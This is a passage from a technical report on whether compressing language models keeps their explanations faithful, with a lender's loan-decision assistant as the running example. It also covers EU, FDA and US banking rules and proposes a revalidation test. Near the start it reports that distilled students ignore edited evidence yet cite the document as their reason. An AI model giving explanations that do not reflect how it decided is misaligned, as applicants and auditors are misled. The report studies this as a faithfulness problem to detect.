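In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the lender's, in which a model answers questions about a document. They used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train a student, Qwen3-4B, to answer questions about scientific papers. To see whether the student used the paper, they changed the one fact in it that determined the answer and asked the same question again. They call it "evidence bypass" when a model that had answered correctly keeps its old answer after the change.

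| Training | Correct on original papers (%) | Correct on edited papers (%) | Evidence bypass (%) | Claims the paper supports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |

On-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used for V4, trains the student on text the student generates. It gave the best accuracy on the original papers but the worst result on every other measure. The student was also less likely to respond that it could not answer when the researchers deleted the relevant passage, doing so in 14.4 per cent of cases instead of 22.0.

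Bypass increased most, by about 20 points, on questions where the student already strongly favoured the original answer before training, without seeing the paper. It increased by about 5 points where that preference was weakest. Distillation seems to have strengthened the student's existing guesses. In the lender's case, a student that already associates certain letters with refusal might still answer "decline" after someone corrects the number of missed payments, and cite the letter as its reason.

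Xu and colleagues compared the student with an earlier version of the same model, so the teacher may ignore evidence just as often. Each bypass rate also includes only the questions that model first answered correctly, so the rates cover different questions. The fall in accuracy on edited papers does not have this problem and supports the same conclusion. The effect is not inevitable. When the researchers showed the teacher exactly which passage contained the answer, the student's bypass rate fell to 14.8 per cent, lower than before any training, and its accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6 per cent.

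## Can a model be compressed so that its explanations are kept?

Compression can preserve a model's explanations to some extent. Developers can train a student model to share some of its teacher's internal workings, and in one small experiment this made the student's attention heads contribute to answers in a way closer to the teacher's. Other researchers have used explanations to choose which weights to prune or quantize, but afterwards they measured only accuracy, perplexity or behaviour, so nobody knows whether the explanations still hold. Models with very few active parts are easier to explain, but so far they do narrow tasks or are very inefficient to train, and explaining one does not explain the larger model it replaces.

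### Matching the teacher's attributions

Ordinary distillation trains a student only to give the teacher's answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AD-KD*, also trained it to give similar weight to the same words. Their method minimises

L = (1 − α) · L_label + α · L_output + β · L_attr

L_label is the error against the correct answers, L_output is the divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and α and β set the balance. The new term, L_attr = ‖a_T − a_S‖, is the distance between the two models' word scores. The software first rescales each list of scores to length 1, so only proportions count. If the teacher scores three words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and the student scores them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, L_attr is 0.69. A student with scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02 would have an L_attr of zero. The method compares scores for every possible answer, so for the lender it would compare those for "approve"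 and "refer" as well as "decline".

The teacher was BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and the student had 66 million. On the development sets of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the student averaged 83.4, compared with 81.6 for ordinary distillation and 84.1 for the teacher. On the test sets the gain over ordinary distillation was smaller, 79.6 against 78.6. Training took 1.2 to 3 times as long.

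The word scores are cruder than the paper's description suggests. Wu and colleagues used integrated gradients with a single step, so their formula takes the gradient only at the actual input. This is gradient times input with a padding token as the baseline, and it gives words small scores when the model is already certain. They also discarded the sign of each score. A student that treated "six years" as a reason to decline could therefore match the scores of a teacher that treated it as a reason not to, although the other two loss terms would discourage this.

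#### Faithful or only similar?

The scores in L_attr come from the student's own gradients, so the student cannot satisfy L_attr by copying the teacher's words, as it could with a written explanation. If the scores match the teacher's, the two models probably respond in similar proportions to very small changes in the input, but they could still respond differently when someone deletes a word.

Wu and colleagues checked only whether the student's attributions were similar to the teacher's. When they varied β, the gap between the two followed the same trend on unseen texts as on training texts, on both datasets they tested. They also showed two examples. In one, the ordinary student overlooked the keyword "Louisiana" and answered wrongly. Neither check tests faithfulness, and a small gap is weak evidence when training has minimised that same gap. A better test would delete the teacher's top-ranked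 words from both models' inputs and compare how far their confidence falls, with an ordinarily distilled student as a control.

Even a perfect match would only preserve the teacher's reasons, so if the teacher relied on the postcode, the student would learn to rely on it too.

### Matching the teacher's circuit

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, matched attention heads instead of word scores. They used CKA, the similarity score that Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied to whole layers:

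CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √[ tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) ]

K contains the similarity between every pair of texts in a batch, as represented by the student's head. L contains the same for the teacher's head, and H subtracts the averages. Because K and L both compare pairs of texts, the heads can have different sizes. Training minimises the student's error on the teacher's answers plus 0.5 · Σ (1 − CKA), where the sum is over the paired heads.

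The teacher was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. One task was to identify which object was in a given box. The other was to identify what a character in a story believed, which might differ from the truth. Earlier researchers had traced circuits for both tasks.

| Model | Boxes: accuracy | Beliefs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.76 |
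| Student, 3 billion, before training | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary distillation, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Circuit heads trained on answers only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Circuit heads also matched to the teacher's | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Circuit heads matched to random teacher heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Matching the right heads helped and matching random ones did harm, so the pairing matters. The pairing rule is odd, though. Wadhwa and colleagues disable each head in turn and pair heads with similar effects, but they measure both effects from the student's starting accuracy, which then cancels out:

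|(P_S − P_S,h) − (P_S − P_T,g)| = |P_T,g − P_S,h|

P_S is the student's accuracy, P_S,h is its accuracy without head h, and P_T,g is the teacher's accuracy without head g. The rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. In the box task, a useless head in the larger student would ideally be paired with a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy by 13 points. The researchers call the rule a heuristic, and it might work better to pair heads by how much removing each one lowers its own model's accuracy.

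#### Did the mechanism carry over?

This is the only one of these compression methods whose developers directly compared the causal roles of internal parts before and after training. They used the 1-billion-parameter student and new examples of the box task. Average CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but the training loss rewarded this directly. Wadhwa and colleagues also patched each head with its output on an altered text and recorded the effect on the answer, which is better evidence because these effects were not part of the loss. The rank correlation between the student's and teacher's effects rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 when the same heads were trained only on the teacher's answers.

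Even with a correlation of 0.55, many heads have different roles. Some influence also moved outside the student's circuit during training. All 20 of the student's most influential heads belonged to its circuit before training, and 18 did afterwards. An auditor could use the teacher's circuit as a first guess about this student, but would have to test it on the student. The researchers did not repeat the patching comparison on the belief task.

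The method also needs a known circuit in the teacher and a student that can already do the task a little. Nobody has published a circuit for declining loan applications, so the lender would have to find one first.

### Using explanations to choose what to prune

An attribution method can score weights as well as words, and an engineer can then prune the lowest-scoring weights. This relies on an explanation of the original model, but does not guarantee that the same explanation will fit the compressed one. Duan observes that researchers usually judge pruning and quantization by perplexity or task accuracy, and those who prune by attribution have mostly done the same.

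#### Relevance

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each weight by the relevance that passes through it, averaged over 128 passages of web text. They then removed the lowest-scoring half of the weights feeding each unit.

| Model | Original: accuracy (%) | Wanda: accuracy (%) | Relevance: accuracy (%) | Wanda: perplexity | Relevance: perplexity |
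|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 48.7 | 45.5 | 44.7 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 59.7 | 55.9 | 54.7 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9 | 57.1 | 55.2 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

Wanda, which doesn't use the model's output, did slightly better than relevance in five of the six comparisons. This is probably because the weights feeding a unit divide up that unit's relevance for any one text, so relevance adds little to a ranking within the unit. It should help more in a ranking across the whole network. When Hatefi and colleagues ranked weights that way to find the circuit for the Mary and John task in a small OPT model, relevance produced a smaller circuit than Wanda did.

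The researchers also removed 100 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of those in one type of layer, that were relevant to toxic replies but not to ordinary text. This reduced toxicity without raising perplexity. The published prompt-by-prompt results cover the same 93 prompts used to select the neurons, so they don't show how well the repair works on new prompts. The researchers also didn't compute attributions for any pruned model.

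#### The effect of switching off a head

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, switched off one attention head at a time and measured Δ(h), the increase in the model's error on reasoning problems. They converted this to an importance between 1 and 10 and multiplied it by the size of each weight:

I(h) = 1 + 9 · (Δ(h) − Δ_min) / (Δ_max − Δ_min)

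score = |w| · I(h)

A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.20, so pruning removes a weight of 0.15 in the least important head first. Feed-forward weights make up most of a model's weights but don't belong to heads, so they receive the average importance of the heads in their layer, which is a crude substitute for a measure of their own importance.

After the method removed 20 per cent of its weights, Llama-3-8B answered 70.8 per cent of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 43.9 per cent after pruning with Wanda and 81.1 per cent before pruning. On school mathematics it scored 65.4 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent with Wanda. At 50 per cent pruning the method failed on this model, with perplexity reaching 428, compared with 56 with Wanda.

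Some of these scores partly reflect formatting. At 50 per cent pruning, the model scored 6.9 per cent on yes/no questions, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. The scoring program read only the final line, so many replies must have lacked a usable answer. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only final answers and that a pruned model could reach a correct one by worse reasoning. In their early trials on a mixture-of-experts model, the design gpt-oss uses, their method did worse than Wanda.

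### Does a faithful circuit guide compression well?

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the parts that best explain a model's answers are the parts worth keeping when the model is compressed. It uses CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits, tests them and uses them to compress models. CircuitKIT measures a circuit's faithfulness with the same fraction used for recovery in activation patching. The score is 1 if the circuit alone keeps the model's full preference for the right answer, and 0 if that preference is no stronger than on an altered input. It has a patching version, in which the parts outside the circuit keep running but receive values from the altered input, and an ablation version, in which the software replaces their output with a constant such as zero.

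The researchers then removed 30 per cent of the structures in Llama-3.2-3B, using several methods to rank them, and tested the pruned models on BoolQ's yes/no questions. The accuracies below are the reported share of accuracy kept, multiplied by the original model's accuracy of 0.755.

| Ranking method | Accuracy | Perplexity (original: 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, an estimate from gradients of the error | 0.775 | 94 |
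| IBCircuit, a circuit method | 0.744 | 156 |
| EAP-GP, a circuit method | 0.700 | 56 |
| EAP-IG, a circuit method | 0.431 | 36 |
| CD-T, a circuit method | 0.379 | 1,407 |
| Wanda | 0.378 | 13,000 |
| Random | 0.392 | 340,000 |

Across ten ranking methods, those with higher patching faithfulness tended to keep less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. However, four of the seven models in the table did worse than random guessing, probably because they gave nearly everyone the same answer, so their order means little. The correlation also covers only one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that its sign changes on other tasks. It is safer to conclude only that patching faithfulness did not identify a good ranking method for pruning.

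A plausible reason is that patching leaves the rest of the network running, while pruning removes it. In another of their experiments, a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85 per cent of a small Qwen model's refusal behaviour under patching. When the researchers switched off everything else, the model's output leaned towards compliance.

Mixed-precision quantization gave a different result. The circuit scores decided which 5 per cent of the model stayed at full precision, while the rest went to 3-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Patching faithfulness again did not predict accuracy (a correlation of 0.23, not significant), but ablation faithfulness did (0.73). Seth and colleagues suggest this is because zeroing a part, as ablation does, resembles quantization error more than patching does. The correlations come from only nine ranking methods, so the result is worth repeating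 before anyone relies on it. Protecting parts by circuit did not do significantly worse than treating all parts alike, but this is not evidence that it does better.

All the faithfulness scores are for circuits in the original model. After compression, the researchers measured accuracy, and also perplexity for the pruned models, but did not check whether the circuits were still there.

### Keeping only the circuit

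A more drastic option is to deploy only the circuit and discard the rest of the model. The lender would then need to explain only this small model, because it makes the decisions. If the lender kept the full model in service and used the small one only to explain it, the lender would have to show that both models use the letter in the same way.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, worked backwards through GPT-2 from its last layer. They replaced each attention head or feed-forward block with its average output and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original's. If the change was below a threshold, they removed the part permanently and kept its average as a constant.

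| Task | Parameters removed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Known circuit heads kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | 82.8 | 99.8 | 25 |
| Naming the right person | 72.3 | 96.5 | 36 |
| Completing an acronym | 63.7 | 78.6 | 40 |

The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, which make up about 39 million of GPT-2's 124 million parameters. Counting them, the largest cut removes roughly 57 per cent of the parameters.

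The last column shows why the small model is a poor substitute for the original. Earlier researchers had traced these circuits by hand, and the extracted year model contains only a quarter of the heads they found. García-Carrasco and colleagues think the missing heads contributed little or could be approximated by their average output. Using an average is harmless if a head's output hardly varies across the test sentences, but that head may respond to other sentences in ways the small model cannot. Comparing heads checks the explanation as well as accuracy, and here it shows large differences.

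Each extracted model does one task, on sentences of fixed length and with a single-token answer. The approach might suit the lender, since sorting letters also needs just one token ("approve", "refer" or "decline"). But letters vary far more than these templated sentences, and nobody has tried the approach on such a task or on a large model.

### Training a sparse model from the start

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built models that are sparse from the outset. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

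The researchers trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error. One circuit, which predicts whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark, has nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

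Gao and colleagues tested these explanations by replacing everything outside a circuit with its average value. The model still performed well on the task, but it did much worse when they removed the circuit itself. They also used one explanation to predict a mistake. A circuit for matching brackets estimates nesting depth by averaging over the text so far, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause an error. The full sparse model failed on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

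These models do not solve the lender's cost problem. Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Making the models sparser at a fixed size produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. The results also do not carry over to a model pruned with Wanda, because such a model typically keeps half its weights and was not trained to work with so few.

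Much of a sparse model also remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed feed-forward weights one at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered. They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule worked reliably on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed. When they compared a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

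Gao and colleagues have begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They add a penalty when a mixture of sparse and dense layers predicts differently from the dense model. They call the results preliminary. A lender could in principle keep its dense assistant and take explanations from the sparse model. However, these would be post-hoc approximations of the kind Rudin criticises, and the lender would have to test each one on the dense model.

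## What must be checked again when an approved model is compressed?

Compressing an approved model does not automatically cancel its approval. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment if an unplanned change affects its compliance, but the Act's definition of that kind of change doesn't mention compression. Whoever compresses the lender's assistant therefore has to measure what changed, and should test its explanations as well as its accuracy.

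### Is compression a "substantial modification"?

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider had not "foreseen or planned" in the initial conformity assessment. This assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the technical requirements for high-risk AI. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

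*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the provider made the change, that party becomes the provider of the modified system. This could happen to a lender that bought its assistant from a vendor and then quantized it. A lender that built the assistant for its own use is already the provider, and quantizing it before first use is part of development.

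Quantization would not change the assistant's purpose of sorting letters, but it could affect compliance, because the technical requirements cover accuracy, robustness, human oversight and transparency. For example, if the instructions for use state the 16-bit model's accuracy and the 4-bit version scores three points lower, the instructions are wrong. The definition requires that compliance "is affected", while *Recital 128*, in the non-binding preamble, refers to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new software architecture. Under either wording, the provider can't rule out an effect without testing.

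Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series. The paper suggests criteria for guidelines that the Commission was still preparing in June 2026. One criterion is whether a change significantly affects requirements such as bias, robustness or interpretability. Schnurr also lists model distillation and architectural modifications among the changes that may affect compliance. The list omits quantization and pruning, although pruning whole layers is arguably an architectural modification.

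The safest course is for the provider to assess the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions together from the start, so that it can switch between them later without making an unforeseen change. A vague statement that the model "may be compressed" would probably not be enough. Recital 128 exempts systems that keep learning after release only if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them.

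If the provider does need a new assessment, it may not have to repeat everything. Schnurr cites the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which manufacturers need not redo tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. After quantization, the provider could keep its description of the training data but would have to repeat the accuracy and robustness tests, because rounding changes most of the weights.

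Compressing one system can also worsen the performance of another that uses its output. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery and another that sets its alarm thresholds from that score. An update improves the first program, but the second then receives scores unlike those in its validation tests and may perform worse. The same could happen if the lender used a language model to extract facts for an ordinary scorecard and quantized only the language model.

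### Does compressing a general-purpose model make someone its provider?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as gpt-oss, but compression will rarely trigger them. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies such a model counts as its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

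Quantization normally falls far below this, because a method such as GPTQ needs only a few GPU-hours. Distillation takes more compute, which the guidelines estimate as

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, whose developers distilled it on 94 billion tokens, comes to about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the teacher's own calculations. That is 7 per cent of the lower fallback threshold.

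This criterion measures the compute used to modify a model rather than how much the model changes. Bad quantization could remove much of a model's ability while using almost no compute. The guidelines don't say that a significant change has to be an improvement, so a severe loss might count as one, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the compute threshold. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that institutions have materially changed models' capabilities by fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute. The law firm thinks a significant change is possible below the threshold.

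DLA Piper also states that quantized and distilled versions inherit the compute of their originals. This makes sense for quantization, because the weights come from the original. But it conflicts with the guidelines on distillation, which let providers exclude the teacher's training compute from a model's cumulative total. A student that starts with layers copied from its teacher is a mixed case, because the guidelines count the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds in.

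These rules apply only to the general-purpose model. A lender could stay far below the compute threshold and still have substantially modified its high-risk lending system.

### Medical devices and banks in the United States

For most cleared medical devices, including software, the maker needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers can reduce the number of submissions with a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the original application, and the maker can then introduce them without another submission. According to the FDA (2024), the plan should describe the changes and how the maker will develop, validate and implement them. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations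 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

A maker that expects to compress its model from 16 to 8 bits could in principle include this change in its plan, along with the exact format, the test cases and the largest acceptable loss. If the plan limited only the loss of accuracy, it could allow a version with much less faithful explanations.

Banks have less guidance on what to recheck. Under the old SR 11-7 letter, regulators expected banks to validate material changes to their models, but its replacement probably does not cover an assistant built on gpt-oss. Even for the models it does cover, the new guidance sets no "enforceable standards", according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) says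 that supervisors will criticise a bank only if insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank still has good reason to revalidate a compressed assistant, because giving applicants inaccurate reasons for a refusal would violate Regulation B.

### Rented models

A lender that rents a model through a programming interface may not know its numerical precision, and the company that runs the model can replace it without the lender doing anything. The AI Act helps only partly, by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems on them and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's list of what the documentation must include has items such as the intended tasks, architecture, parameters, input and output formats, and information about the training data, but it does not mention numerical precision.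 A provider might treat precision as one of the technical specifications, but the list does not clearly require this.

The documentation also goes to the company that builds the system, so a lender using a finished product would have to ask its vendor for it. Providers of open models may be exempt from supplying the documentation. Anyone can check the precision of an open model they download, but a company hosting that model for customers might run a different version.

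In one of Schnurr's examples, a vendor replaces the model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that quantized the model without telling its customers.

The lender can ask for a contract that specifies the model's version and precision and requires notice of any change. It should also generate and store each explanation when it makes the decision. If it waits until an applicant complains, the service may be running another model, and LIME or SHAP would explain that model rather than the one that made the decision.

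To detect unannounced changes, the lender can send the same letters every day and compare the answers. If a change alters a share p of answers, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen letters reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Singh's collection of benchmark comparisons, the median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 4.8 per cent for newer quantized models. At that rate, a test of 100 letters would detect the change 99 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent of answers changed, as in the study of 8-bit decisions, 100 letters would be enough 63 per cent of the time, and 300 letters 95 per cent of the time. Adding letters on which the model is nearly undecided would help, because quantization flips uncertain answers most often. However, a rented model's answers may vary even when nobody has changed the model, so the lender first needs to record how often this happens.

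### A proposed test

The following procedure is a proposal based on research on compressed models, not an official standard. It assumes that the lender has both the model it validated and the compressed version. If the model was released at 4 bits and not compressed further, the lender can use only the steps that need a single model.

1. Before seeing any results, fix the exact model file, the software, the prompt, the attribution method and the pass marks. The number of bits isn't enough, because in the study by Wang and colleagues one official 4-bit file did far worse than other quantized versions of the same model.
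2. Run both models on the same real letters, drawn at random from recent applications. Leave out any letters used to calibrate the compression or to choose between compressed versions.
3. Compare the answers letter by letter, and count changes in each direction.
4. Generate the explanations from the compressed model itself, since that is the model that will make the decisions. Generate explanations from the original only for comparison.
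5. Measure the noise before measuring agreement. Repeat the attributions on one model with different random seeds, and count a difference between the models as real only if it is larger than 95 per cent of the differences between those runs. The study that rounded people's ages used this rule for SHAP.
6. Test faithfulness separately on the compressed model. Delete the top-ranked words and check that its confidence falls more than when random words are deleted. For written explanations, plant a hint and record both how often it changes the answer and how often the explanation then mentions it. For counterfactual examples, run the edited letter.
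7. Have people rate a sample of explanations without knowing which model wrote them.
8. Check the results for each group of applicants, and read the letters with the largest changes.

Step 3 needs more than a test of average accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong (b) with the number that went from wrong to right (c). A common version is

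χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

In Singh's most extreme comparison, b and c were equal, so the statistic was zero even though about a third of the answers had changed. The lender should therefore also report b + c and the number of changes from one wrong answer to another, such as from "refer" to "decline" when "approve" was correct.

Agreement and faithfulness need separate tests because one can be good when the other is poor. Tropeano and colleagues recommend including measures of explanation and calibration in every evaluation of a pruned model. The lender should also correct comprehensiveness scores for any general fall in the model's confidence.

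Wang and colleagues had at least two people rate the explanations from each version. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 for verbal explanations and 0.64 for counterfactuals, where 1 is perfect agreement. Language models cannot yet reliably replace human raters. Good ratings from people do not make up for failing the faithfulness tests.

Checking each group separately matters because changes can cancel out in the average, as they did in Hua and colleagues' study of social bias. If the lender checks many groups, a few will look bad by chance, so it should retest those groups on new letters before concluding that compression caused the problem.

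### How many letters are enough?

Suppose the lender draws 300 decisions at random, and the compressed assistant gives the same principal reason as the original in every one. If the true rate of change were p, the chance of finding no changes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The lender can therefore be 95 per cent confident that compression changes the principal reason in no more than about 1 per cent of such decisions. Finding one change would raise the bound to 1.6 per cent, and finding three would raise it to 2.6 per cent. A bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 letters with no changes. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, even a rate of 1 per cent would mean 1,000 applicants with a different principal reason.

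The bound applies to applicants as a whole, and the bound for a small group is much looser. If only 15 of the 300 letters came from applicants under 25, finding no changes among them would give an upper bound of 18 per cent for that group. To get a bound of 1 per cent, the lender would need about 300 letters from that group alone.

The lender also needs a fixed rule for what counts as the same reason, such as treating "missed", "arrears" and "late payments" as one. Even then, the lender may never get a perfect result if its attribution method is noisy. If two runs on the same model give different principal reasons 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 matches in a row is about one in five million, even if compression changes nothing. Averaging over more runs would reduce this noise.

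Finding no changes doesn't show that the reasons are true. Both models could rely on the postcode while the attribution method incorrectly gives missed payments as the reason in all 300 letters. Regulation B requires lenders to disclose all the principal reasons, so a lender that gives applicants three should compare all three. The bound holds only for this compressed file and for applicants like those in the sample, so the lender needs a new sample if it switches to another file or starts lending to a different kind of customer.
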